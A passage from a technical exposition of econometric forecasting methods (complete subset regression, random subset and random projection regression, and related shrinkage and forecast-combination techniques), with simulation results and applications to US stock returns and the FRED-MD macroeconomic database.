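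The table gives the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which each method's MSFE is below that of a forecast equal to the past average. The results for each method use its best setting, chosen with hindsight.

| Method | 8 matter, correlation 0 | 8 matter, 0.5 | 8 matter, 0.95 | 4 matter, 0 | 4 matter, 0.5 | 4 matter, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 3.50 | 24.62 | 37.56 | 1.00 | 7.13 | 12.53 |
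| Ridge | 3.50 | 24.31 | 37.47 | 1.02 | 7.03 | 12.50 |
| Elastic net | 2.22 | 22.83 | 36.97 | 0.53 | 5.99 | 12.33 |
| Lasso | 2.16 | 22.49 | 36.75 | 0.38 | 5.87 | 12.19 |
| Bayesian averaging | 1.32 | 21.64 | 36.86 | 0.24 | 5.36 | 11.94 |
| Bagging | 1.75 | 20.85 | 34.55 | 0.42 | 4.77 | 9.62 |
| Full regression | −1.23 | 19.58 | 32.56 | −5.59 | 0.62 | 5.40 |

CSR and ridge never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. In the fourth column, ridge is slightly ahead because the formula's best k is 2.67, and k has to be a whole number. Both methods clearly beat the full regression. The methods that discard predictors usually do worse than those that keep them all. This is more surprising when only four of the eight predictors matter than when all eight do.

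When all eight predictors matter, the best k falls from 4 when they are uncorrelated to 1 at a correlation of 0.95, where almost any predictor can substitute for the others. However, all the useful predictors in these designs have equal positive coefficients, which favours CSR.

### Quarterly US stock returns

The main application forecasts the return on the S&P 500 share index minus the return on Treasury bills. The 12 predictors include dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates and spreads, inflation, and companies' share issues and investment. Elliott and colleagues fitted the first regressions to data from 1947–1964, forecast the first quarter of 1965, and then added one quarter at a time until the end of 2010. The benchmark is the average past return.

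The table gives the results for fixed values of k. The p-values come from the Clark-West test. The last column is the extra risk-free return per year that an investor with moderate risk aversion would value as much as the forecasts. It doesn't deduct trading costs.

| k | Out-of-sample R², % | p-value | Value to investor, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.002 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
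| 3 | 3.9 | 0.006 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| 9 | −6.1 | 0.046 | −0.1 |
| 12 | −16.9 | 0.090 | −2.7 |

The best results come from k = 2 to 4, as expected from Theorem 2. The gain is small in absolute terms. With k = 2, the root mean squared error falls from about 8.4% to 8.3% a quarter. The Clark-West test can mislead a forecaster, as in the row for k = 9, where it is significant at the 5% level although the forecasts were 6% less accurate than the past average.

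For every k up to 10, CSR beat the single regressions chosen each quarter by two standard selection criteria, AIC and BIC. The regressions chosen by AIC used about five predictors on average, and those chosen by BIC used about three. With k from 1 to 6, CSR also beat the simple average of all 4,096 possible regressions. About 61% of those regressions have six or more predictors, so averaging them all shrinks the coefficients too little.

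These results use the k that performed best in hindsight. Elliott and colleagues also chose each method's setting every quarter from its past performance and tested the result from 1970 onwards.

| Method | Best setting, 1965–2010 | Setting chosen from past data, 1970–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| CSR | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Ridge | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Best single predictor | 2.3 | −9.8 |
| Bayesian averaging | 1.9 | −1.6 |
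| Bagging | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Elastic net | 0.2 | −4.7 |
| Lasso | 0.1 | −2.1 |

*Out-of-sample R², %.*

CSR ranked first in both tests, but its lead in the second is modest, with a p-value of 0.07. The procedure always chose k = 2 or 3, each of which had scored about 4% in the longer test. The fall to 1.5% must therefore come from leaving out the first five years or from switching between the two values at bad times. If the early years are responsible, the 4% figure depends heavily on 20 quarters in the 1960s.

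The comparison with ridge is also not quite fair, because ridge's performance was still improving at the heaviest penalty Elliott and colleagues tried. Heavier penalties might have narrowed the gap. Repeatedly switching to the single predictor with the best record so far produced errors almost 10% larger than forecasting with the past average did.

#### Unequal weights within a subset

Step 4 of CSR gives every regression the same weight, including those that contain only useless predictors. Elliott and colleagues tried weights based on how well each regression fitted the past. Since all the regressions have k predictors, none gets an advantage from its size. With k = 2, these weights raised the R² only from 4.10% to 4.14%, and the changes for other values of k were equally unimportant.

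With a longer record of past forecasts, a forecaster can be more selective about which regressions to average. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025) scores every regression on its last 500 forecasts, weighting recent errors more heavily. It sorts the regressions into five clusters by score and takes a trimmed mean of the forecasts in the best cluster. Its rationale is that averaging all the regressions works badly when only a few are good. Few macroeconomic series have close to 500 past forecasts.

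*Random Subset Averaging* (2025) runs regressions on random subsets of the predictors and divides the regressions into several groups. It combines the forecasts within each group, using weights that can be equal or learned from the data, and then weights and combines the groups' forecasts.

### Quantile versions

Least squares gives a lot of influence to a few extreme quarters, and stock returns have many of those. *Quantile regression* forecasts a chosen point in the distribution of outcomes, such as the median or the level that returns will fall below 10% of the time. For a quantile τ, it minimises the sum of

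τ × error when the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × size of the error when it is below

With τ = 0.1, the loss from an outcome one point below the forecast is nine times the loss from an outcome one point above it, so minimizing the average loss lowers the forecast until only a tenth of the outcomes are below it.

Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues, in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, combine quantile regression with complete subset regressions (CSR). For each of several quantiles, they run a quantile regression on every set of k predictors and average the forecasts. They then combine the quantile forecasts into a forecast of the return. One of their rules gives weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 to the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. If these quantile forecasts are −9, −3, 2, 6 and 10, the combined forecast is 1.6. Other versions combine the quantiles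 for each set of predictors first and then average across sets, or learn the quantile weights by constrained least squares.

Meligkotsidou and colleagues use past data to choose k separately for each quantile, because a predictor that helps to forecast crashes may be of little use for ordinary quarters.

Their approach reached an out-of-sample R² of up to 5.64% for US stock returns, compared with 4.10% for ordinary CSR, which corresponds to a 1.6% lower MSFE. Both figures are the best of several versions, but Meligkotsidou and colleagues tried many more versions of their own method, so the true advantage is probably smaller. Kynigakis and Panopoulou's *Modeling the distribution of key economic indicators in a data-rich environment* also reports better estimates from aggregating information across quantiles, for macroeconomic series.

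### Whether stock returns are predictable at all

Goyal and Welch showed in 2008 that many popular predictors couldn't consistently beat the average past return out of sample. Consistent with this, only five of the 12 predictors in the 2013 study had a positive R² when used alone, so the case for predictability depends on combining predictors.

Leroux and colleagues tested complete subset regressions (CSR) on monthly US data, with forecasts for 1970 to 2014 and horizons of one to 12 months. Averages of the forecasts from many different kinds of model predicted S&P 500 returns best at short horizons, and CSR did at longer ones. At every horizon, both beat two versions of the *random walk*, a model in which past data don't help predict future changes beyond a possible constant trend. Leroux and colleagues conclude that stock returns are predictable "to some extent".

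*Does a lot help a lot?* warns against relying on good fits to past data. For US market returns and the returns on several investment styles, methods that merge the information in many predictors fitted the past remarkably well, but their errors on new data were highly volatile.

The evidence favours a small amount of predictability, but its size is quite uncertain. If the variance of the forecasts is 4% of the variance of returns, the R² measured over 184 quarters has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a measured R² of 4% is compatible with a true gain anywhere from zero to 10%. The studies also cover much of the same historical period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate samples would be.

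### Many predictors

Macroeconomic databases often contain more predictors than a forecaster has periods of data. The full regression then has no unique solution and Theorem 1 doesn't apply, but CSR still works because each regression needs only enough data for k predictors. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2015) study this case in *Complete subset regressions with large-dimensional sets of predictors*. They prove that CSR reduces variance, and their simulations show a favourable trade-off between bias and variance when there are many weak predictors. CSR forecast US unemployment, GDP growth and inflation more accurately than regressions on single predictors and a dynamic factor model, which compresses the predictors into a few common components.

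The loss formula helps explain why CSR suits many *weak* predictors, though it is only a rough guide here because it assumes uncorrelated predictors and a long record. With ten predictors and S = 4, CSR reduces the loss from 4 to 2.86. Adding 90 useless predictors leaves S at 4 and raises the best possible loss to 3.85, hardly better than using no predictors. If the added predictors are as informative as the first ten, S rises to 40, and CSR reduces the loss from 40 to 28.6. Adding predictors therefore helps when most of them contain some information, or when they are correlated with others that do.

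#### Screening before CSR

Screening out useless predictors also reduces the number of regressions, which is 5,852,925 even with only 30 predictors and k = 8. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes a simple approach in which the forecaster regresses the target on each predictor separately, ranks the predictors by their t-statistics and applies CSR only to the top-ranked ones. Keeping 20 predictors and setting k to 4, for example, requires only 4,845 regressions.

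Leroux and colleagues use two screening rules to choose predictors for factor models. The first keeps a predictor if its t-statistic is above 1.28 or 1.65 in a regression that also includes recent values of the target. The second runs a lasso on all the predictors and keeps those with non-zero coefficients. Forecasters can use either rule before CSR. Kotchoni, Leroux and Stevanovic (2019) later found in *Macroeconomic forecast accuracy in a data‐rich environment* that combining regularisation with model averaging was generally hard to beat and gave the best forecasts of real economic variables.

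Screening adds error because the predictors with the largest t-statistics are selected partly by chance. Among 100 useless, uncorrelated predictors, the top 20 will have t-statistics averaging about 1.75 in absolute value. With k = 4, CSR on all 100 would multiply their coefficients by 0.04, while CSR on the selected 20 multiplies them by 0.20. Using a smaller k after screening offsets some of this difference. As with any variable selection, the forecaster has to repeat the screening at every forecast date.

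Ranking predictors by their individual t-statistics can miss those that are useful only in combination. If growth depends on the gap between two interest rates that normally move together, neither rate may look useful by itself. The ranking can also fill the list with near-copies of one strong predictor. Keeping at most a few from each group, such as prices, interest rates and surveys, prevents this. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which predictors are useless can instead keep them all and run a random sample of the regressions, as *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) does with 1,000 regressions.

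## Random subsets and random projections of many predictors

*Random subset regression* is complete subset regression (CSR) on a random sample of the possible regressions. *Random projection regression* uses randomly weighted sums of all the predictors. In *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, Boot and Nibbering (2016) developed a theory that covers both methods and tested them on 130 US economic series.

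### One matrix for both methods

Here p is the number of predictors, which was K in the formulas for CSR. Both methods multiply the predictors by a matrix R with p rows and k columns, and each column gives the weights for one new predictor. In random subset regression, each column has a single 1, in a different row from the other columns, and zeros elsewhere. In random projection regression, every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows one possible R of each kind for four predictors and k = 2.

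| Predictor | Latest value | Subset, column 1 | Subset, column 2 | Projection, column 1 | Projection, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Interest rate | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Business survey | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Share prices | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| **New predictor** | | **−0.5** | **0.3** | **1.69** | **−0.25** |

The subset keeps the interest rate and share prices and ignores the other two predictors. The projection uses a little of everything.

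Principal component regression also fits this description, since it uses the few weighted sums that capture most of the predictors' variation. So does variable selection, which picks the predictors that fitted best in the past. Both methods calculate R from the data, so R is subject to sampling error. A random R avoids this error, but most single draws of it are poor.

### The algorithm

1. Set aside the variables that belong in every regression, such as the intercept and the target's own recent values.
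2. Standardise the remaining p predictors, using only the data available on the forecast date.
3. Draw a random matrix R and use it to turn the p predictors into k new ones.
4. Regress the target on the variables from step 1 and the k new predictors.
5. Apply the same R to the latest values of the predictors, and put the results into the regression to get a forecast.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and take the simple average of the forecasts.

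Standardising matters for random projections because their forecasts depend on the predictors' units. If one interest rate is in basis points and everything else is in per cent, its variance is 10,000 times too large and it dominates every random sum. Random subsets and CSR give the same forecast in any units.

The overall size of the random weights doesn't affect the forecast, because the regression in step 4 estimates new coefficients for the sums. Doubling every entry of R simply halves those coefficients. With k = p, either method gives the same forecast as the full regression.

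### Why averaging the draws helps

As the earlier formula for the simple average showed, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the forecasts' average squared error. This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, and it also holds for forecasts from random draws:

(y − average forecast)² ≤ average of (y − forecast)²

Averaging over random draws therefore can't give a higher expected squared error than using one draw. This alone doesn't justify using random draws, because a single random regression may be very inaccurate.

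### Boot and Nibbering's error bounds

The bounds are in the same units as the loss formula for CSR, in which a loss of 1 adds σ²/T to the MSFE. Like the formula, they assume coefficients only a few standard errors from zero, and they require a long record.

Let q be the number of variables that are in every regression, and S the total strength of the signal in the other p. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of those p predictors and c the column of their covariances with the target, multiplied by √T/σ. Then

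loss ≤ q + k + S − (k/p) c′M⁻¹c

The variance part, q + k, is the number of coefficients in each regression. The full regression has q + p, so with 100 predictors and k = 10 the reduction is large. The remaining terms are the squared bias from compressing p predictors into k. Using none of the p predictors would give a squared bias of S, and the last term is the part of S that the k new predictors remove.

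The two methods differ only in the matrix M.

| Method | M | Weight on Σ |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | uΣ + (1 − u)D | u = (k − 1)/(p − 1) |
| Random projections | vΣ + (1 − v)m̄I | v = (p(k + 1) − 2)/((p + 2)(p − 1)) |

D contains the predictors' variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, m̄ is their average variance, and I is the identity matrix. With k = 1, the bound for subsets depends only on each predictor's own variance, since a regression on one predictor can't adjust for its correlation with the others. The bound for projections depends almost entirely on the average variance. With k = p, both matrices equal Σ, the bias disappears, and the bound equals the loss of the full regression.

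Boot and Nibbering show that neither method's bound is lower for every possible set of coefficients. The labels of the two matrices are swapped in that comparison, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

#### What the bound measures

If the predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the bound is the same for both methods, and an exact formula is also available. Leaving out q, they are

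bound = k + S(1 − k/p)

exact loss = k²/p + S(1 − k/p)²

The first line is the expected loss from a single random regression, because the proof starts from Jensen's inequality and then works with one draw at a time. The second line is the earlier loss formula for CSR. With 100 predictors, S = 10 and k = 9, one random regression has an expected loss of 18.1, which is worse than the loss of 10 from using no predictors. The average over all draws has a loss of 9.1, and the full regression has a loss of 100.

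The bound is therefore a poor guide to the best k. In this example it rises steadily with k, so it is lowest when k is zero. It also understates how large S can be before random subsets stop beating the full regression. The limit is p according to the bound, but p(p + k)/(p − k) according to the exact formula, or 186 for 100 predictors and k = 30. The bounds are more useful for choosing between the two methods for a given set of predictors.

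### How many draws are enough

Boot and Nibbering prove that a number of draws proportional to (p log p)/k is enough to bring the loss as close as desired to the loss from averaging over all possible draws.

For random subsets, the reason is that every predictor has to appear in about the right share of the regressions. With 100 predictors and k = 10, (p log p)/k is 46, using natural logarithms. Each draw leaves out any given predictor with probability 0.9, so after 46 draws an average of about 0.8 predictors have not yet appeared. After 1,000 draws, each predictor has appeared about 100 times, give or take 10. The logarithm arises because the draws have to continue until the last of the p predictors has appeared.

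The theorem gives only a rate of growth, and the constant multiplying it depends on the predictors and the accuracy required. For their simulations with 100 predictors, Boot and Nibbering drop the division by k, which gives a more cautious figure of p log p, or about 460, and then use 1,000 draws. With 781 predictors, p log p is about 5,200, and they use 6,000 draws.

Fewer draws often do nearly as well. Averaging N independent draws instead of using the full average increases the loss by 1/N of the gap between the loss of one draw and the loss of the full average. In the example above, the gap is 9.0, so averaging 100 draws gives a loss of 9.2 and averaging 1,000 gives 9.1. With uncorrelated predictors and the best k, one draw has twice the loss of the full average, so averaging 100 draws gives a loss within 1% of the full average's, however many predictors there are.

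A forecaster can check this by dividing the standard deviation of the forecasts across draws by the square root of the number of draws. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the average of 1,000 has a random error of about 0.016 points, which is too small to matter for a growth forecast.

### Checking the formula for the best k

For uncorrelated predictors, the loss is lowest at k = pS/(p + S), as with CSR. Boot and Nibbering test this formula in simulations with 100 randomly correlated predictors, of which 10, 50 or all 100 matter. Each design has 200 periods and 10,000 repetitions. Each nonzero coefficient equals b × σ/√T, or roughly b standard errors, so S averages b² times the number of predictors that matter.

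The table compares the formula with the results for random projections. The last two columns give the squared error relative to forecasting with the historical mean.

| Predictors that matter | b | Signal S | Best k, formula | Best k, simulated | Relative error, formula | Relative error, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.976 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 8 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
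| 50 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 20.0 | 16 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 28.6 | 21 | 0.714 | 0.638 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 0.667 | 0.568 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50.0 | 36 | 0.500 | 0.422 |
| 50 | 2 | 200 | 66.7 | 46 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 2 | 400 | 80.0 | 56 | 0.200 | 0.188 |

The formula works well for weak signals but gives too large a k for strong ones. Correlation between the predictors is the likely reason, since it also lowered the best k in the earlier CSR simulations. The short record also lowers the best k, because large regressions have more estimation error than the formula assumes. But this extra estimation error would make the simulated errors larger than the formula's, and they are smaller in every row.

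Small mistakes in k add little error. With S = 10, k = 10 gives a relative error of 0.872 instead of 0.864. But when the signal is weak, a large mistake can make the forecast much worse than the historical mean. With S = 2.5, the squared error is 3.5 times that of the historical mean at k = 25 and 11.7 times at k = 50. With correlated predictors, the formula's k is best treated as an upper limit.

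These ratios show larger gains than a real forecast would, because the simulations measure error without the target's unavoidable noise. With S = 10 and 200 periods, the signal's variance is only 5% of the noise variance, so a 14% cut in the rest of the error lowers the full MSFE by less than 1%.

### When each method wins

Projections and subsets shrink the full regression's coefficients differently, which is easiest to see with two predictors and k = 1. In the first case, taken from the earlier CSR example, both predictors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, then have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. In the second case, the predictors are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The table shows how much of the full regression's estimate each method keeps after averaging over all draws.

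| Method | Correlated: sum | Correlated: difference | Uncorrelated: variance 1.9 | Uncorrelated: variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random projections | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

A random projection, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the predictors, gets most of its variation from whatever varies most, whether that is one predictor or a movement that many predictors share. A regression on that sum therefore mostly captures the effects of high-variance directions. Ridge regression also favors these directions, and with two predictors and k = 1 it gives exactly the same forecast if the penalty is chosen correctly. With more predictors, the forecasts match only approximately.

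Random subsets include each predictor equally often, whatever its variance, so uncorrelated predictors are all shrunk by the same proportion. But like complete subset regressions, random subsets heavily shrink the difference between two similar predictors.

In every case, the two shares add up to 1, the value of k. So k, unlike a ridge penalty, is the number of coefficients the forecaster is in effect estimating.

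Boot and Nibbering's bounds lead to the same conclusion for many uncorrelated predictors. With p = 100 and k = 10, 90% of every predictor's signal is lost in the bound for subsets. In the bound for projections, the loss is 70% for a predictor with four times the average variance and 97% for one with a quarter of the average variance. Projections should therefore do better if the useful predictors have high variance, and subsets if they have low variance.

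#### The factor experiments

Boot and Nibbering tested this prediction by replacing the 100 predictors with their 100 principal components, or *factors*, which are uncorrelated sums of the predictors, ranked from highest to lowest variance. The ten strongest factors drive the target in one set of simulations, and the factors ranked 46th to 55th drive it in the other. Each method uses its best setting, and the figures are again squared errors relative to the historical mean.

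| Factors that matter | b | Projections | Subsets | Ridge | Lasso | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest ten | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.955 | 0.721 | 0.887 | 0.992 |
| Strongest ten | 1 | 0.428 | 0.842 | 0.429 | 0.485 | 0.300 |
| Strongest ten | 2 | 0.205 | 0.580 | 0.206 | 0.150 | 0.078 |
| Middling ten | 0.5 | 1.013 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.501 |
| Middling ten | 1 | 1.003 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.176 |
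| Middling ten | 2 | 1.001 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.060 |

When the strongest factors matter, projections have about half the error of subsets at b = 1. At b = 0.5, they even beat principal component regression, which uses the right model here. When middling factors matter, only subsets beat the historical mean, and they reduce the error by at most 8%.

Random subsets and random projections treat the factors differently only if the factors keep their own variances. If a forecaster rescaled the uncorrelated factors to a variance of 1, the two methods would give the same average forecast. Most forecasters start from standardised economic series. The low-variance directions in these series come from correlation, and random subsets shrink them, as random projections do. In the nine simulations without factors, the relative errors of the two methods never differ by more than 0.001.

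### Forecasting 130 US series

The main test uses FRED-MD, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's monthly database of US economic and financial series. Boot and Nibbering forecast each of 130 series one month ahead from January 1980 to December 2014, which gives 420 forecasts per series. Every regression includes an intercept and the target's last four values. The methods choose from, shrink or combine the other 129 series and two older values of the target. Each month, the forecaster chooses k from past performance, with k = 0 as an option, and averages the forecasts from 1,000 draws.

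The table gives each method's MSFE relative to that of an autoregression on the last four values, averaged over the 130 series. *Partial least squares* resembles principal component regression but chooses its weighted sums of the predictors by their covariance with the target.

| Method | Average relative MSFE | Best of all methods, % of series | Less accurate than subsets, % of series |
|---|---|---|---|
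| Random subsets | 0.923 | 40.0 | – |
| Random projections | 0.929 | 17.7 | 56.9 |
| Ridge | 0.930 | 4.6 | 66.9 |
| Lasso | 0.935 | 18.5 | 70.8 |
| Principal components | 0.959 | 3.8 | 89.2 |
| Partial least squares | 0.965 | 7.7 | 81.5 |
| Autoregression | 1.000 | 7.7 | 83.8 |

Random subsets rank first on every measure, but the four leading methods are close. The average relative MSFE of random subsets is less than 1% below that of ridge regression and nearly 4% below that of principal components. Principal components are not significantly better than either random method on any series in a Diebold-Mariano test.

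Choosing k was not difficult, because any value from 10 to 30 gives similar results. With k fixed at 15 throughout, the averages would have been 0.925 for subsets and 0.930 for projections. The forecasts get much worse only when k is very large. At k = 100, the averages are 1.245 for subsets and 1.309 for projections. Principal component regression usually works with far fewer dimensions. For industrial production, its best number of factors was about six, while both random methods did best with k above 30.

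Adding more predictors didn't improve the forecasts. For four important targets, Boot and Nibbering added five older values of each series as predictors, which raised the number of regressors to 781, with only 174 months in the first estimation sample. The relative MSFE of random subsets rose from 0.820 to 0.878 for industrial production and from 0.906 to 0.978 for the Treasury bill rate. It also rose for unemployment and inflation, and random projections did worse on all four targets. The loss formula predicts this when most of the added predictors contain little new information.

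The figures come from the August 2017 revision of the working paper, and Nibbering's dissertation, *The Gains from Dimensionality* (2018), reports the same ones. The working paper's abstract says that the random methods beat all competitors on at least 66% of the series, which is easy to misread. Random subsets beat each competitor outside the random family separately on at least that many series, but beat all the methods at once on only 40%. The abstract of the published version, Boot and Nibbering's *Forecasting using random subspace methods* (2019), drops the percentage and refers to better forecasts of key macroeconomic indicators. Nibbering's *Propositions accompanying the dissertation The Gains from Dimensionality* calls randomly selecting from many weak predictors "a simple and often not a bad thing to do".

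### How much projections add to ridge

Projections beat ridge on 58% of the 130 series, but the average gain is 0.1% of the autoregression's MSFE. If the series were independent, 58% would be less than two standard errors from an even split. Economic series tend to move together, so the evidence for projections is probably weaker than that.

Among the four main targets, projections and ridge differ most on inflation, where projections score 0.870 and ridge 0.901. Ridge with one fixed penalty would have scored 0.869, so the gap seems to come from a poor choice of penalty rather than from ridge itself. On an older set of 132 series ending in 2003, the two methods tie for industrial production and unemployment and differ by at most 0.003 for inflation and the Treasury bill rate.

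Theory also suggests that they should be close. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, study predictors that each combine a few common factors with their own noise, and a target that depends on the same factors. Principal component regression keeps the strongest directions in full and drops the rest (*hard thresholding*). Ridge regression and random projections keep most of the strong directions and a little of the weak ones (*soft thresholding*).

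With N predictors and T periods, the share of a true factor that ridge and projections lose is of order

N^(1−α)/k

and the share of each noise direction that they keep is of order

k/min(N, T)

The exponent α measures how widely the factors affect the predictors. At α = 1 the factors drive most of the predictors' variation, and lower values mean weaker factors. For ridge, k is the inverse of the penalty, suitably scaled. A larger k keeps more of the factors' information but adds more noise. Weaker factors need a larger k and so result in more noise.

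Boot and Keijsers prove that, under the same conditions, all three methods approach the best possible forecast as the data grow. In their analysis, ridge and projections improve at the same rate. That rate can be slower than for principal components when factors are weak and there are many more predictors than periods.

Their tests on monthly and quarterly US data fit this result. Principal components gave the best forecasts for only about 10% of the variables when the estimation window had more periods than there were predictors, but for close to 40% when it had a third as many periods as predictors. With 40 quarters of data and 120 predictors, principal components are therefore also worth testing, despite their poor showing in the longer FRED-MD test. In small simulated samples, though, they did badly when the factors were weak and the predictors' own noise was correlated over time, while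 ridge and projections stayed stable.

For point forecasts, random projections are mostly another way to do ridge regression, with more computation. Trying 100 values of k with 1,000 draws each takes 100,000 regressions per forecast, whereas trying 100 ridge penalties takes 100. But k is a whole number with an obvious range, while the right range of ridge penalties varies with the data. A forecaster who already uses ridge has more to gain from adding random subsets than random projections, because subsets shrink the coefficients differently and did better in the FRED-MD test.

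### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on random projections usually justify them with a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. They proved that a random projection can map points with very many coordinates to points with far fewer while nearly preserving all the distances between them. The number of coordinates needed depends on the number of points and the accuracy required, but not on the original number of coordinates.

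This is because a randomly weighted sum of the differences between two months' predictor values has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the squared distance between the months. The average of the squares of k such sums therefore estimates the squared distance. Its relative standard error is √(2/k), or 32% with k = 20 and 10% with k = 200, whether there are a hundred predictors or a million.

Preserving every distance at once takes more. A standard version of the lemma, for n points and a maximum relative error of ε in the squared distances, requires

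k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 200 months and an error of up to 50%, this is about 254 random sums. FRED-MD has only about 130 series, so the lemma can't explain why 15 or 30 random sums are enough to forecast them. It is more relevant to problems with many thousands of predictors, such as forecasting product sales from the words in consumer reviews. Boot and Nibbering mention the lemma as the usual justification but don't need it, because they bound forecast errors directly and their method averages over many projections.

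### Bayesian compressed regression

In 2015, Rajarshi Guhaniyogi and David Dunson proposed *Bayesian compressed regression*, which also multiplies the predictors by a random matrix before fitting a regression. It places a prior distribution on the coefficients of the k random sums and produces a probability distribution for the forecast. Gary Koop, Dimitris Korobilis and Davide Pettenuzzo applied the idea to large *vector autoregressions*, which forecast many series together from the past values of all of them.

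Bayesian compressed regression differs from Boot and Nibbering's method mainly in that it weights each random matrix by how well its regression explains the data, after allowing for the prior, instead of equally. These weights can be very unequal. With 200 periods, the same k and a weak prior, a draw with a 5% lower residual variance than another gets roughly 1.05¹⁰⁰, or 130, times the weight. A few lucky draws can then dominate the average and remove much of the benefit of averaging. Equal weights avoid this, and in the earlier test on stock returns, weighting subsets by their past fit made almost no difference.

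### Recent variations

Newer work adapts the random matrix to the structure of the predictors or changes how often each predictor enters the regression. *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* (2026) describes random projection as a way to run a regression with more predictors than observations. It notes that random projection also works for kernel methods, which use non-linear transformations of the predictors.

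*Random Subset Averaging* gives theoretical conditions under which its two layers of averaging can beat random subspace methods, but the forecaster has to tune the probability that a predictor enters a subset. Tuning may be worthwhile with a long record, but with a short one it adds selection error, which equal probabilities avoid.

*High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* uses a separate random matrix to project each of two groups of predictors. One group contains environmental variables and their past values, and the other contains admissions for other types of illness. The paper does not project the intercept or the latest eight values of the target series.

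Separate matrices are useful when a small group of predictors matters. If 10 of 130 standardised predictors are financial and a single matrix covers them all, the financial predictors contribute on average only 8% of the variance of each random sum. A separate matrix gives them k random sums of their own, however many other predictors there are. This adds coefficients to every regression, so a forecaster with a short record should use fewer sums per group to keep the total about the same.

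## Using subsets and projections on the forecasts themselves

A forecaster with a hundred forecasts can use them as the predictors in a random subset or random projection regression. Each small regression estimates weights for a few forecasts, and averaging the regressions gives every forecast a weight. Kozyrev (2024), in *Forecast Combination and Interpretability Using Random Subspace*, combined forecasts of US GDP growth this way.

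Forecasts differ from most raw predictors in that they are all highly correlated and their simple average is a sensible default. They also usually have short track records. Kozyrev notes that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't suit the method because its changing membership often leaves too short a history for each forecaster.

### What k controls

With k = 1, each regression contains an intercept and one forecast. The regression on forecast i predicts

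past average of y + bᵢ(fᵢ − its past average)

where bᵢ is the covariance of the forecast with the outcome, divided by the forecast's variance. If the slopes are similar, averaging over all N regressions gives the simple average, corrected for its past bias and rescaled by the common slope. With k = N there is only one regression, and it is Granger and Ramanathan's method C. Values of k in between give combinations in between.

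Suppose 20 forecasts have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The full regression's weights can be split into their average and their deviations from it. The table shows how much of each part remains after averaging over all subsets of size k.

| k | Average weight kept | Differences between weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.211 |
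| 10 | 0.995 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both columns would equal k/20 if the predictors were uncorrelated. With finished forecasts, even k = 1 keeps most of the average weight, so k mainly determines how much the combination relies on learned differences between forecasters, which are the hardest part to estimate from a short record.

Random projections keep less of the average weight when k is very small. For k = 1, Boot and Keijsers's formula for the average over all draws implies that 69% remains in this example. The random weights in a sum sometimes nearly cancel, which leaves a predictor made up mostly of disagreements between the forecasters.

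### The pull towards the historical mean

The intercept absorbs any loss in the average weight, so the combined forecast moves towards the target's historical mean. Lowering k never leads to the simple average, and at k = 0 the combined forecast is the historical mean.

Noisy forecasts should be pulled somewhat towards the historical mean, but small subsets pull them too far. Suppose each of the 20 forecasts is the best possible forecast, with variance 3.6, plus independent noise, with variance 0.4. A regression on one forecast has a slope of 0.9 to allow for that forecast's noise. Averaging the 20 forecasts removes most of the noise, so the right slope for the average is 0.994. If the historical mean is 2% and the forecasts average −4%, averaging the predictions of the single-forecast regressions (k = 1) gives −3.4%, whereas the right slope gives −3.97%.

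With known variances, the MSFE over all quarters at k = 1 is only about 0.03 above the simple average's. But the largest mistakes come in deep recessions and strong booms, when the forecasts are far from the mean.

The problem comes from correcting each forecast before averaging. Liu and Vasnev (2026) make a similar point about persistent errors in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, where they note that correcting the forecasts before averaging them requires more estimation than correcting the average, and generally gives a different result.

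### Keeping the simple average in every regression

The remedy is to include the simple average f̄ in every regression and apply the subsets or projections only to the deviations from it, dᵢ = fᵢ − f̄. Each small regression is then

y = a + b f̄ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₖzₖ + error

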